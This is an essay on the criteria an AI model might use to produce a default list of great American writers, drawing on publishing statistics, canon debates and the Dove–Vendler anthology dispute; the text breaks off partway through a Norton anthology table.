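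A case can be called typical because it is close to the average or because it is close to someone's idea of what the group should be like. Readers often treat Twain or Hemingway as typical of an ideal America, though neither was an average writer. Chasalow and Levy show that an ideal can also shape research, as it did in *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose one with few Black and immigrant residents, and left Black students' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions. One newspaper told its readers that the resulting picture represented millions of Americans.

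Coverage requires at least one member from each relevant part of the population and ignores proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a 1971 suggestion by Harry V. Roberts that institutions choose committees this way, to limit the biases of whoever appoints them. A list of ten is about the size of a committee, so coverage suits it better than a miniature does. The list could include a colonial poet, a slave narrative, a realist novel and a modern play without matching any census. But someone still has to choose the parts, and a list chosen to cover literary forms could consist of ten white men.

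In politics, being representative can also mean standing for a group. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin linked representativeness with likeness, so that people stand for others by resembling them. Chasalow and Levy give two reasons why likeness matters in politics. People who share a group's experience may be better advocates for it, and they may know things about its life that outsiders don't. However, there are competing grounds for choosing a representative, including expertise and a mandate from voters.

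American crop reports show how choosing typical people can conflict with choosing experts. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to select a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. Those reporters were useful because they were unlike their neighbours. In the 1920s farmers began reporting only on their own farms, and the reporters' exceptional standing became a defect because the department needed data from ordinary farms. Great writers are like the early crop reporters. Readers value Emily Dickinson for seeing what other people in Amherst did not, so anyone who thinks great writers should resemble the population needs to give a separate reason.

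### How the record becomes skewed

A group can lose representation at every stage between learning to write and appearing in online discussion. A library's collection doesn't show the earliest losses, because the books were never written. Before the Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write. Richard Jean So, a literary scholar at McGill University interviewed in *The History of Publishing Is a History of Racial Inequality* (Ho, 2021), considers education a huge barrier even now, because few people can write a book without a good one.

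Women's share of published books depends heavily on the kind of book. In *The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation*, Waldfogel (2023) matched authors' first names to official data on names and sex. Women wrote 10% of the nineteenth-century books in the Library of Congress. Their share reached 18% by 1960 and nearly 40% by 2010, and a few years later women accounted for over half of new US copyright registrations for books. The nineteenth-century figure is probably a little low, because matching first names misses women who published anonymously or under a man's name.

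Women's share of fiction has a very different history. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, studied 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from academic libraries. Women wrote about half of the titles around 1850 but only about a quarter around 1950. To check whether the libraries' buying habits had produced the decline, they also sampled by hand four years of *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine that recorded many books the libraries lacked. The decline there was, if anything, steeper. Women could write half of all novels but only a tenth of all books in the same period because the libraries also held law, theology, science and history, nearly all of it by men.

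Scholars disagree about why women's share of fiction declined. Gaye Tuchman and Nina Fortin argued that novel-writing gained status after 1840 and attracted men, while reviewers and publishers' contracts put women at a growing disadvantage. Ellen Miller Casey read the reviews in the *Athenaeum*, a leading British periodical, and found little sign that men were displacing women. Other careers were also opening to women, whose share of nonfiction grew during the same decades. Underwood and colleagues consider both the arrival of men and the new careers plausible causes of the decline until about 1940. The difference matters because a woman who preferred journalism to novels was not excluded from literature in the way a woman rejected by publishers was.

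In 2020, So and the journalist Gus Wezerek published the best-known figures on race in the *New York Times*. According to their method, as quoted by BookBrowse (2020), they took English-language fiction from the most prolific publishers and kept titles that had a digital edition and that at least ten libraries held. This left 8,004 books published from 1950 to 2018. They identified the author's race for 7,124 of these, and white people had written 95% of that group, according to the passage in ArtsJournal's *By The Numbers* (2020). Even if writers of colour had written all of the other 880 books, the white share would be about 85%. The figure describes the big publishers rather than all American fiction, because the count leaves out small presses, and So told Ho that some of those were very different.

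So's *Redlining Culture* follows literary novels through later stages. According to Ho's summary, between 1950 and 2000 white authors wrote 97% of the novels that Random House published and 90% of the novels that major periodicals reviewed, and they won 91% of major prizes. These percentages cover different sets of novels, since reviewers and judges considered books from many publishers, but they still suggest that most of the exclusion happened before a book reached a reviewer.

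Gains at this stage have proved fragile. Morrison, who was also a novelist, brought in many Black authors as an editor at Random House. After she left, the firm went back to about one Black novelist a year, according to Literary Hub's *The Inertia of Whiteness in the World of Postwar Publishing*. McGill News' *A deep dive into racial inequality in the literary world* reports So's finding that a rise in prizes for minority authors in the late 1980s didn't last. A more recent rise is larger. Non-white authors' share of novels at four big publishers went from 9% in 2019 to 16% in 2023, according to later research by So and Dan Sinykin described in Publishers Lunch.

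Teaching changed more than publishing did. In *Counting on The Norton Anthology of American Literature*, Fredner and Porter (2024) found that white authors fell from 81% of the names in the anthology's first edition, in 1979, to 57% in 2022, while women rose from 22% to 36%.

The online stage is the hardest to measure. Waldfogel's data include about 200 million ratings from Goodreads, a book review website, where the average book by a woman attracts more readers than the average book by a man. For recent books, online attention doesn't seem to add to the skew against women. But Goodreads users read a lot of new popular fiction, while a model answering a question about great American writers draws more on criticism, encyclopedias and study guides. Women received about 30% of mentions in Toro Isaza and Kopp's audit, which suggests that those sources remain skewed, though the models may have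 added some of the skew.

Reputations can also recover. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it appeared in 1851, and few readers remembered him when he died forty years later. Critics returned to his work around the centenary of his birth in 1919. Fredner and Porter's *The Norton Anthology as Literary Data* quotes a survey, described in 2016 by the Norton anthology editor Robert Levine, in which Melville was the most frequently taught author, ahead of Hawthorne and Whitman. A model trained on the record of 1900 would almost certainly have left Melville out of its ten. His recovery depended on critics in the 1920s being able to find and read his books, which is rarely possible when no publisher accepted an author's manuscript.

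### How many places each reference gives

Each stage gives a possible reference distribution, a set of group shares to judge a list against. The table shows how many women a list of ten would include if it matched each distribution, rounded to a whole number.

| Stage | Reference | Women's share | Places in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential writers | The population | about 50% | 5 |
| Published | Nineteenth-century books in the Library of Congress (Waldfogel) | 10% | 1 |
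| Published | Fiction around 1850 (Underwood and colleagues) | about 50% | 5 |
| Published | Fiction around 1950 (Underwood and colleagues) | about 25% | 2 or 3 |
| Published | New US copyright registrations in the 2010s (Waldfogel) | just over 50% | 5 |
| Taught | Norton anthology, 1979 (Fredner and Porter) | 22% | 2 |
| Taught | Norton anthology, 2022 (Fredner and Porter) | 36% | 4 |
| Discussed online | Mentions in models' book lists (Toro Isaza and Kopp) | about 30% | 3 |

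This choice can change whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. The ten writers listed earlier as the best were Hawthorne, Melville, Whitman, Dickinson, Twain, James, Faulkner, Stevens, Ellison and Morrison. The first six wrote mainly in the nineteenth century and the other four in the twentieth. If the list should represent all published books, where women's share is 10% for the first period and 18% for the second, the expected number of women is 0.6 + 0.7, or about one. If it should represent fiction, where the shares are 50% and 25%, the expected number is 3 + 1, or four. The list has two women, so they are overrepresented by the first measure and underrepresented by the second. Fiction is the better measure for the novelists, but neither measure is very good for the poets Whitman, Dickinson and Stevens.

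A single list is also weak evidence about the process that produced it. Among lists of ten names drawn at random from a pool that is 22% women, about one in twelve would include no women (0.78^10 ≈ 0.083). Chasalow and Levy explain that the statistician Jerzy Neyman dealt with this problem in 1934 by applying "representative" to a sampling method and its average performance instead of to any one sample. His definition doesn't much help someone who sees only one list.

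The references for race differ just as much. PEN America's *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) reports that people of colour are 42% of the American population but about a quarter of regular adult readers. A list of ten would include four writers of colour if it matched the population, two or three if it matched the readership, and at most one if it matched the big publishers' fiction since 1950.

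The right baseline depends partly on whose conduct is in question. *Where Things Stand* (Gay, 2012) is about the race of authors whose books the *New York Times* reviewed. One reader replied that the better baseline was the number of non-white authors who had published books that year, because the whole industry was to blame, not just the newspaper. That baseline is right for judging the newspaper, because comparing reviewed books with published books isolates what reviewers did. Comparing published books with the population shows what had happened before the reviewers chose. But published books are a poor target for a list, because using them would mean accepting whatever publishers did as fair.

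Population figures are also a problematic standard because they change over time. Fredner and Porter note that Indigenous people are about 1% of the present U.S. population but were once everyone living in what is now the United States. Asian Americans and Latinos reached their current shares fairly recently. An anthology that runs from the colonial period to the present can't match the population of every period at once, and neither can a list of ten. Fredner and Porter conclude that neither historical nor present demographics can settle an editor's choices.

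The categories matter as much as the date. In *Redlining Culture*, So lists the ten authors with the most titles among the most-reviewed books, and only one is Black. Mosaic's *An Attempt to Demonstrate American Literary Racism Slights the Jews* (2022) objects that three of the ten, including Philip Roth at the top, are Jewish, and that So counts them simply as white. Under Mosaic's categories, at most six of the ten places went to non-Jewish white writers, less than their share of the population throughout the period. Both sets of categories show the same shortage of Black writers, but they differ on who took the other places, and in particular on whether a group that had itself faced exclusion counts as part of the majority.

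### The case for reporting the record

Fidelity is the aim of reporting the record as it stands. One argument for it is that a person who asks which American writers are great is often asking which writers other people consider great. That question has a factual, if untidy, answer, which the person can check against syllabuses, prizes and criticism. If a model moves some names up to match census demographics without saying so, the person learns something false about what critics think.

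People also need to know what others know. William Bennett's *To Reclaim a Legacy* defended a shared cultural heritage, and even readers who reject his list have reason to take the point seriously. Journalists and examiners refer to Huck Finn and Gatsby without explaining who they are. A newcomer who asks for ten names and gets ten neglected writers may enjoy them all and still not understand those references. Fredner and Porter want a more diverse canon, but they also defend a small one because it helps students choose what to read in limited time.

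Requiring the model to follow published criticism also restrains its developer. A developer could otherwise change the mix of names for millions of users, in whichever direction its managers favoured, without anyone noticing. With this rule, outsiders can check the model's lists against that criticism.

However, there is no single record to follow. A list based on nineteenth-century publishing includes one woman, while a list based on current teaching includes four. Both can claim to report the facts, so choosing between them requires a reason other than accuracy. Current criticism and teaching are the better standard for the word "great", because publication figures show who got into print, whereas critics and teachers have compared the books and can change their minds, as they did about Melville.

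Even once the record is settled, a list can represent it faithfully in two ways. Suppose that critics admire a hundred American writers, 36 of them women, but only two women are in the top ten. A list of ten that follows the critics' order has two women, while one that reflects the make-up of the hundred has about four. The critics' order better fits a request for ten great writers, but critics rarely agree about who is ninth and who is fourteenth, so an editor can change the last few names without contradicting the record.

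Current models may not be faithful in either sense, because later training narrows their answers towards the most probable names. Including some names beyond the usual ten would therefore make the answer more accurate, even leaving justice aside.

### The case for correcting it

Under corrective representation, a list should offset exclusions that shaped the record. This aim rests on the claim that the missing writers were not missing because they had less to offer. Waldfogel's study gives a way to test this claim. If publishers and authors could predict how well a book would do, they would already be publishing all the best books, and any additional ones would do worse than the weakest book on sale. If nobody could predict success, additional books would do as well on average as existing ones, and a group that wrote x% of the books would attract about x% of the readers.

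Between 1970 and 2020, women went from publishing a third as many books as men to publishing the majority. Waldfogel compared this growth with Amazon sales of 8.9 million titles, Goodreads ratings, bestseller lists and major prize nominations. Women's share of readers and honours rose roughly in proportion to their share of books. The same pattern held within genres, so the growth of romance doesn't explain it. Waldfogel found no sign that the new books had displaced books by men. In his model of the market, the additional books raised the benefit to readers by about a quarter, and readers who mostly chose male authors also gained.

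When more women published, the newcomers were about as successful as the authors already publishing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier barriers had kept out only weak writers. The evidence is limited to sales, ratings and prizes in recent decades, and very few books in any period become classics. But anyone who attributes women's small share of older lists to merit alone needs to explain why women's results did not fall behind once they published more.

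Accurate figures about the past can also mislead outside literature. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The companies cited census data showing higher death rates among Black Americans, which was unsurprising so soon after slavery, and treated the difference as permanent. The historian Dan Bouk calls this "fatalizing", the use of past data to assign a group its future. A list of writers does far less harm than a discriminatory insurance policy, but a reader who takes the list as a measure of what each group can achieve makes the same mistake as the insurers.

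Correction helps most when a group was well represented among published authors but is poorly represented among the authors critics discuss. Much of the women's fiction of the 1850s is in this position. The books are available, and a list can send readers to them. When people could not learn to write, or publishers refused their manuscripts, most of the missing books don't exist. A list that gives such a group its share of the population has to draw heavily on the few members who did publish. It may still be a good list, but it does nothing for the people who never got to write.

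Another argument is that lists made now affect the future record. Publishers estimate a new book's prospects by comparing it with earlier titles, known as comps. The Millions' *How White Are Your Comp Titles?* (2019) summarises research by the *Los Angeles Review of Books* which found that the comps are even whiter than the publishing workforce, which is roughly 86% white. An author of colour who resembles none of the usual comps is harder to sell to a publisher, and so less likely to become a comp for anyone else. A model's default answer could have the same effect if teachers use it to draft reading lists and journalists use it to write articles.

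It is less clear how much a skewed list changes what its readers believe. In the closest experiment, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then showed them image search results with altered proportions of men and women. On average, people's later estimates moved about 7% of the way towards the proportions in the results. At that rate, someone who believed that women wrote 20% of the great American books, and then saw a list that was half women, would raise the estimate to about 22%. The effect might be larger with repeated exposure, or because people may know less about writers than about nurses and engineers. But a single list probably changes which books people read more than it changes their beliefs about groups.

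Supporters of correction also have to say when to stop. So told Ho that he has no definition of equality in the arts and isn't aiming at "some perfect 50-50 thing". He wouldn't consider a result of 60% white the most pressing problem, but he would consider 97% or 98% to be one. This approach avoids a dispute about the exact reference when a list has ten white men, because that list falls short of nearly any reference. It helps less with a list that has two women and two Black writers, because whether that list falls short depends on which reference one accepts.

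### Guillory's objection

Both sides so far have assumed that a canon can represent social groups well or badly. Guillory rejects this framing in *Cultural Capital* (1993). He argues that canon formation has less to do with representing groups than with distributing cultural capital, sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for knowledge and habits of speech that bring social advantage. Schools distribute this capital because they control who learns to read and write well.

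Unlike a member of Congress, Dickinson has no constituents who can remove her and casts no votes that affect their lives. Adding a Latina novelist to a syllabus gives Latinas nothing like another seat in Congress, and the novelist may have had far more schooling than most of the people she supposedly represents. Guillory even doubts that the canon exists as a body an author could join. In a line that Fredner and Porter quote, he calls it "never other than an imaginary list", since no anthology or syllabus contains all of it.

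So's findings give the objection some support. American literature anthologies became much more diverse in the 1980s and 1990s, while the big publishers hardly changed. In So's view, the new syllabuses and Morrison's fame created an illusion of wider success, and scholars missed the inequality in publishing because they weren't counting. A post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes a familiar account of the period, that the political left failed to win broader economic and political equality and turned to fighting over the university instead. On this account, people fought over reading lists because they could change them.

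One reply is that representation involves more than votes. Chasalow and Levy point out that likeness can inspire trust even when it leads to no action, and that including people with different experiences can add knowledge. A reading list without Frederick Douglass or Harriet Jacobs lacks knowledge about American slavery that a sympathetic outsider couldn't supply. This is a reason to read their books for what they contain, and it doesn't require treating either writer as a delegate.

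Lack of schooling may be the main reason enslaved people are missing from both publishing and the canon. But it doesn't explain why women wrote about half of the English-language fiction published around 1850 and yet made up only 22% of the writers in the first Norton anthology. Part of that gap comes from the anthology's sermons and political writing, which men dominated, but some of it must come from the choices of later critics and editors, which a different list can reverse.

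Guillory's theory also gives a reason to care about default answers. If familiarity with certain books brings social advantage, a free assistant that names and explains them gives some of that advantage to people whose schools did not. A student without well-read parents or a good library loses out if the model replaces all the famous names with neglected ones, or if it never mentions the writers universities have added to their courses since 1979, because an educated person is now expected to know those writers too.

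For the request about American writers, the most defensible reference is therefore the current judgement of critics and teachers. The list should cover a range of the writing they value without copying its proportions. Based on the 2022 Norton, a list of ten would include about four women, but three or five would be just as faithful. Guillory's objection still affects how a model should explain the list. The model can say that *Beloved* is worth reading because it is among the most admired American novels of the past fifty years, but it shouldn't say that Morrison is there to represent Black women, since they didn't choose her as their representative.

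## Deciding what earns a name its place

Critics and teachers disagree about which writers belong on a list partly because they value different things in a book. Rita Dove, a former US poet laureate, and Helen Vendler, a Harvard critic and authority on the poet Wallace Stevens, argued about this publicly in 2011. Dove had spent four years choosing the contents of *The Penguin Anthology of Twentieth-Century American Poetry*, and Vendler attacked the book in the *New York Review of Books*. Dove replied to the magazine in more than 1,700 words, and Vendler answered that she stood by her review.

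Newspapers treated the quarrel as one about race, since Vendler is white and Dove is Black. According to Bromley (2011), Dove was the first person of colour to be the sole editor of such a major general anthology. The dispute is also useful because Dove explained in several interviews what had earned a poem its place, so we can compare her explanations with a hostile expert's reading of the result.

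### Vendler's objections

Vendler (2011) began with the poets she considered most significant: T.S. Eliot, Robert Frost, William Carlos Williams, Stevens, Marianne Moore, Hart Crane, Robert Lowell, John Berryman and Elizabeth Bishop. She said some readers would add Ezra Pound. All ten are white, and two are women. Dove had included 175 poets, and Vendler denied that any century of poetry in English had produced that many worth reading.

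She also objected to how Dove divided the space. Stevens has six pages, while Melvin Tolson, a Black modernist known for dense, allusive verse, has fourteen. Five of the six Stevens poems come from his first book, published in 1923, so the selection skips more than thirty years of his work. Vendler wondered whether Dove thought the later poems too hard for her readers, admired Tolson more, or felt Stevens already had enough exposure. None of these explanations fitted the rest of the book, which includes Eliot's "The Waste Land", a poem both difficult and extremely well known, and thirteen pages of a demanding poem by John Ashbery. Vendler concluded that "no principle of selection emerges". The introduction didn't help her, because Dove called the contents "a reflection of my sensibilities" and left readers to detect her quirks for themselves.

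Vendler nevertheless suspected two preferences, one for plain language and one for minority poets. As evidence of the second, she pointed out that fifteen of the twenty youngest poets came from minority communities. The proportion is lower across the whole book. In *1900-2000!*, the poet Jericho Brown estimates that about a quarter of all the poets in Dove's anthology are people of colour. If he is right, they make up only about 29 of the other 155, or 19%.

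The suspicion about plain language doesn't fit Tolson well, since an editor who wanted easy poems would hardly have given him fourteen pages. In 2000 another leading critic, Marjorie Perloff, complained that Cary Nelson's *Anthology of Modern American Poetry* gave Tolson 52 pages and Frank O'Hara eight. Stanford Humanities Center's *The Tolson Exception* recounts her objection that every word of Tolson's long poem needed a footnote.

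Page counts are a poor measure of esteem. The book has about 650 pages, or fewer than four per poet, so Stevens got more than the average. Ashbery's thirteen pages went to a single long poem, and nobody took them to mean that Dove thought him twice as good as Stevens. But Vendler was right that a reader couldn't tell from the book why one poet had more space than another.

### Dove's criteria

Dove's clearest statement came in an interview, The Writer's Chronicle's *Editing The Penguin Anthology of 20th Century American Poetry* (2011). She said that being good, or even great, was not enough to get a poem in. It also had to meet at least one of four criteria:

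- A **representative** poem captures the mood of a particular time.
- An **emblematic** poem does much the same. Dove explained the two words together, with "The Waste Land" as her example.
- A **transformative** poem changes what later poets can do. Haki Madhubuti's work qualified because it broke with traditional metre and showed what spoken language could do in a poem.
- An **indicative** poem comments on its era, much as a social anthropologist might. Dove mentioned Kenneth Koch's "Fresh Air" and Audre Lorde's "Power".

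The rule therefore has two parts:

good AND (representative OR emblematic OR transformative OR indicative)

This rule excludes both an excellent poem that neither reflected nor changed anything and a historically important poem that is badly written. Here "representative" means reflecting the mood of a time, not matching the shares of groups in a population.

Vendler said that Dove included some Black poets for their "representative themes rather than their style". She was partly right, since themes did count. The disagreement is over whether Dove enforced the first part of the rule. Vendler's test case was "Black Art", a violent and antisemitic poem by Amiri Baraka. She wrote of it that "a theme is not enough to make a poem".

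Poetry Foundation's *Rita Dove Defends Anthology in Wake of Helen Vendler Review* (2011) quotes at length from Dove's published reply, in which she called "Black Art" "historically seminal" and said that a good anthologist can read against personal taste. This defends the poem's effect but not its quality, so it meets only half of her own rule. She comes closer to a full defence in the conversation with Brown, where she describes rereading poems whose message she might loathe but whose language she found powerful. A critic can disagree with her about the language of "Black Art", but that is an argument about quality, which is the argument Vendler wanted to have.

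Dove's reply also answers the complaint about numbers. She wanted to offer many of the century's best poems and to help readers who might then explore further. RealClearBooks' *Literary Heavyweights* (2011) quotes a line in which she supposed that Vendler would rather she "declare a Top Ten". Someone could accept both Vendler's ten and Dove's 175, because a reader who wants to explore a century of poetry needs more names than one who wants only its greatest poets.

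The rule determines which poems are eligible but doesn't rank them, so Dove relied mainly on impact to decide how many pages each poet should get. She told Bromley that she kept asking whether a poem had changed how people saw the world or themselves. She defended Tolson in similar terms. Critics had dismissed his *Harlem Gallery* as not "black" enough, but she thought it helped readers appreciate later poets such as Frank Bidart and Harryette Mullen. This is a good reason to include Tolson, but it doesn't explain why he has more than twice as much space as Stevens, whose influence on later poets was at least as great.

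Dove thought the historical record on gender was unfair but still kept its proportions of men and women, which a reader who saw only Vendler's review would not have guessed. She told The Writer's Chronicle that American poets were mostly male well into the second half of the century, and that she could not in good conscience "skew historical facts" for the sake of political correctness. She also called the male dominance of the 1970s a bulwark and welcomed its decline.

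### Why Ginsberg and Plath are missing

The anthology has nothing by Allen Ginsberg or Sylvia Plath, two of the most famous American poets of the century. Dove wanted to include both, but a reader with no other information would conclude that she thought little of them.

Anthology editors must pay to reprint poems still in copyright, often by the line. Dove expected her budget to be generous, but publishers' first demands far exceeded it. She negotiated with them herself, and most lowered their fees. HarperCollins, which controlled the work of Ginsberg, Plath and Sterling Brown, did not. Dove told The Writer's Chronicle that she had offered to pay its line fees in full and print fewer poems by the three. The company insisted that she take every poem she had first asked about and pay the same high rate for all its poets. One of the HarperCollins poets offered to give up his royalties, without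 effect. The day before the book went into production, HarperCollins withdrew all pending contracts, and Dove lost all its poets. This is her account, and she was angry when she gave it.

She disclosed the problem in her introduction and asked readers to excuse the "involuntary gaps". The English poet James Fenton, quoted in *Great Regulars* (2011), thought this "just not good enough" and mainly blamed Penguin, which could have found the money.

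Other editors face the same costs. Madisonian's *Canon Fodder* (2006) describes Kevin Dettmar's work on the twentieth-century part of a Longman anthology of British literature. Five lines of W.H. Auden cost about as much as a page of Salman Rushdie. Caryl Churchill's agents wanted $10,000 and a percentage of the book's gross income for one play, so Dettmar left it out.

Fees may even explain the six pages of Stevens that annoyed Vendler most. *Poetry Knockdown Harvard Prof Disses* (2011) reports that permission problems stopped Dove from including several Stevens poems she wanted. Vendler had considered three explanations for the thin selection, all about Dove's opinions and none about cost. The literary magazine Shenandoah later noted that Dove attributed some omissions to cost and allowed that "buried antipathies" might lie behind others. It suggested an afterword to clear things up. According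 to The Kenyon Review's *On the Anthology* (2011), such gaps "cloud or confuse" a reader's sense of the book's authority.

Readers can learn more from a name's presence on a list than from its absence. To include Tolson, Dove had to read his work, choose it and pay for it. A poet could be missing because Dove disliked the work, didn't know it, ran out of space or couldn't afford it, and the table of contents doesn't show which.

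A model can name any writer without paying a permission fee, so fees can't directly explain why it leaves out Plath. But its omissions have other hidden causes. Its training data may have included little about a writer, or that writer's name may have been slightly less probable than another at the tenth line. Past permission fees could also affect its choices indirectly. Dove worried less about Ginsberg and Plath, whose poems anyone can find online or in a library, than about the lesser-known poets whom the same company kept out. A poet like Brown depends more on anthologies for readers, so each omission probably leads to fewer classes and essays on his work, and less text for a model to learn from.

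### The test of time

In her review, Vendler accepts that tastes differ and that any critic can be wrong, but she thinks the passage of time brings "a certain objectivity" about who was right. This suggests an attractive rule for a default answer, which is to name the writers people have kept reading.

The rule can't settle the argument about Dove's youngest poets, who were born between 1954 and 1971 and were still in mid-career. Vendler had to predict which of them later readers would value. The Millions' *Race and American Poetry* (2011) points out that critics who appeal to future readers tend to imagine readers who share their taste. It also asks why the preferences of professors in the next century should count for more than those of current readers.

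Dove also appealed to time. In Publishers Weekly's *Shaking Up the Canon* (2011), she called the twentieth century "a closed chapter" and said she could now see how things had begun to "shake out". But she also said that people in 1960 had seen the century completely differently. An editor applying the test of time in 1960 would have been as confident as one applying it in 2011, but would have reached a different answer.

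Harold Bloom gave the best-known argument for the test when he defended the Western canon against critics he called the "School of Resentment". He held that great works last because of aesthetic strengths such as originality and mastery of language. In his view, later writers do more than professors to keep a book alive, because they can't avoid responding to it. This part of his argument is close to Dove's defence of Tolson, although he and Dove had very different tastes.

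Bloom also edited a selection from the first ten volumes of the *Best American Poetry* series, leaving out most of what their editors had chosen. He wrote that the poems he chose "will endure", but only if readers kept up a kind of appreciation that had prevailed from Emerson's time until the later 1960s and now survived in "isolated pockets". This condition weakens his case, because if the poems need readers with a particular training, their survival depends partly on schools and critics.

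Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1988), in *Contingencies of Value*, made that dependence the centre of her theory. She compared the survival of classics to the evolution of species, rejecting both the idea that powerful institutions conspire to preserve them and the idea that generations of readers keep discovering the same timeless virtues in them. A text lasts if it suits the conditions it meets, and being chosen changes those conditions in ways that can help it last longer. Teachers assign a poem, publishers keep it in print for them, critics write about it because people study it, and the next generation grows up with it as an example of what good poetry is.

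Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose teachers choose one after another between two equally good novels. Each novel starts with one supporter, and each teacher picks a novel with a probability equal to its share of supporters so far. In the long run, every split between the two novels is equally likely, so there is a one-in-two chance that one of them ends up with more than three-quarters of the classes. A later observer might easily mistake that lead for evidence that it was the better novel.

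Now suppose one novel is better, so that each of its existing supporters counts for 10% more when a teacher chooses. It will eventually take nearly all the classes, as Bloom would expect, but very slowly. After 10,000 choices, the weaker novel is still ahead by luck about 30% of the time. Real reputations are less rigid than in this model, because critics can revive a forgotten writer, as they did Melville.

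The Kenyon Review's essay gives a small example of the effect Smith describes. Its author at first found Tolson's poems opaque, and no argument could have made them clear. But the poems kept appearing in anthologies and on syllabuses, so the author reread them and came to think Tolson "criminally under-read". Their inclusion prompted the rereading, but the author could still have disliked them.

Smith's opponents focus on what a reader finds in the text. According to a University of Alberta critique, she credits institutions with too much power, since studies find that people read in their own way outside the classroom and that a text's formal features still shape how they read it. *Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock*, a set of notes from the University of Alberta, questions her claim that a work which radically undercut the establishment would not survive, and mentions Shelley's *Prometheus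 Unbound*, a revolutionary poem that has survived.

Altieri (1983), in *An Idea and Ideal of a Literary Canon*, took a position between the two. He admitted that ideals often hide special interests, but thought that some canonical works plainly "transcend any single structure of social interest". This suggests that appeal to readers with different interests is a better test than age. Emily Dickinson has admirers among critics who agree about little else, and readers in many languages who never had an American teacher. A poem of the same age that has spent a century on the same kind of syllabus in the same country has passed fewer independent tests.

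Bloom is right that lasting works usually have qualities that reward reading, since institutions have promoted plenty of books that readers dropped as soon as they could. Smith is right that generations don't judge works independently, because each mostly chooses from what the last one kept. Long survival is therefore good evidence for a writer, but its absence is much weaker evidence against one, because many writers who didn't last never had enough readers to be tested.

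### How a model differs from an editor

Dove's name is on the cover of her anthology, and she had to answer for everything in it, including her decision to print her own poems. She told Bromley that leaving herself out would have been "silly", since every other major anthology since the 1980s had included her. People can reject that reason, but they know whom to argue with. An AI company is responsible for its model, but nobody there picks the ten writers in a default answer, so a critic who asked why the list has Twain and not Stevens would find no one who had made that choice.

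An anthology also has an introduction, where the editor can explain the choices. The Kenyon Review's *The Anthology Blues* (2013) argues that an editor who changes the canon has to offer more than a feeling that some poets are more important, and has to answer people who defend the old choices. Dove had reasons, but she explained them most clearly in an interview rather than in the book, so Vendler's complaint about the introduction was fair. A model that repeats the usual names is selecting by fame, and that criterion needs a reason too.

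A model can give its criterion in the same reply as the list, which should make the list easier to judge than an anthology. However, an explanation given after the names may not be the reason they were chosen. If a user asks why Hemingway is on the list, the model will probably mention his influence on prose style, whether or not that was why he was selected. The criterion should come first, because a model chooses each word based on the words before it. An opening such as "Ten writers whom critics rate highly" can then affect which names follow, although it doesn't guarantee that all ten will fit.

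Finally, readers can compare an anthology with its rivals. Anyone who thought Dove unfair to Stevens could buy Nelson's anthology or the Library of America's and see which choices were peculiar to her. The Kenyon Review's 2011 essay suggested going further and collecting dozens of ideal tables of contents from poets and critics. A model's default answer comes without alternatives to compare it with, but unlike a printed book, a model can apply a different criterion as soon as the user asks and show how the names change.

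### What each word in a request commits the answer to

Dove asked Bromley, "What constitutes 'great'?", and wondered what to do with poems that were important in their day but had since lost their influence. Her rule helps answer this by separating kinds of merit that "great" combines. If a user chooses a more exact word, the answer makes a more exact claim about each name, which someone can check.

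| Word in the request | What the answer claims about each writer | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best | The writing is of higher quality than that of the writers left out | Critics who have read both prefer someone else |
| Important | The work changed literature or the wider world | Nobody can say what would have been different without it |
| Representative | The work shows what a period, place or movement was like | Most other writing from that setting is very different |
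| Classic | Readers have valued the work over several generations | People stopped reading it once schools stopped assigning it |

The word "best" means the answer has to rest on Vendler's kind of argument, about language and form. A model can't include a writer for a theme or a historical role, or exclude one for being well known. It can still disagree with Vendler, because someone who thinks Tolson is the better poet is also making a claim about quality.

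Calling a writer "important" is a claim about the writer's effects, so the model should be able to name them. Harriet Beecher Stowe belongs on a list of important writers because *Uncle Tom's Cabin* influenced the argument over slavery, whatever a critic thinks of its prose. The word leaves open whether the effect has to continue, so Dove's question about faded influence applies here. "Important in the history of American literature" and "important to writers today" would produce different names.

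A representative name has to represent something in particular. If that is a period, an ordinary writer may represent it better than a brilliant one. Dickinson is among the best American poets of the nineteenth century, but her poems were unlike almost everything magazines printed at the time. Longfellow would give a more accurate idea of what people read then.

An answer that calls a writer "classic" relies on the test of time, which has the weaknesses that Smith identified. The word is reasonable for Hawthorne but doubtful for a writer whose first book came out twenty years ago.

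"Great" in the worked example is best read as Dove read it, with quality as a requirement and impact as a further reason. Upton Sinclair then does not make the ten, because his claim rests on influence alone. Stevens remains a strong candidate because critics admire him and he influenced many later poets. Dawn Powell, whose satirical novels have devoted admirers, meets the quality requirement but has influenced other writers less, so she would be a better answer to a request for something new to read.

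Asking for writers also differs from asking for works. Dove told Publishers Weekly that she tried to be "more loyal to the poems" than to the poets, which let her be less reverent about reputations. One superb poem was enough to get a poet into her book. A list of writers encourages judging whole careers, which favours Henry James, with some twenty novels, over Ralph Ellison, who published one in his lifetime. But *Invisible Man* is among the most admired American novels, and a writer doesn't have to produce a lot to be great. A model that includes Ellison should name the book, because his place on the list depends on it.

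## Making room on a short list

Many more than ten American writers combine quality with influence, so a model with a settled definition of "great" still has to leave most of them out of a list of ten. Anthology editors face the same problem on a larger scale. They can make the book longer, give each writer less space, or drop one writer to add another.

### Ten editions of the Norton

For *Counting on The Norton Anthology of American Literature*, Fredner and Porter recorded every author and work in the contents pages of ten editions, 464 authors and 3,374 works in all. No other publisher's general anthology is used nearly as much in American college courses. The 2022 edition is still the latest on W. W. Norton's page for the anthology. The table shows six of the ten editions.

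| Year | Authors | Works | Women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 131 | 1,160 | 29 (22%) | 84 (64%) |
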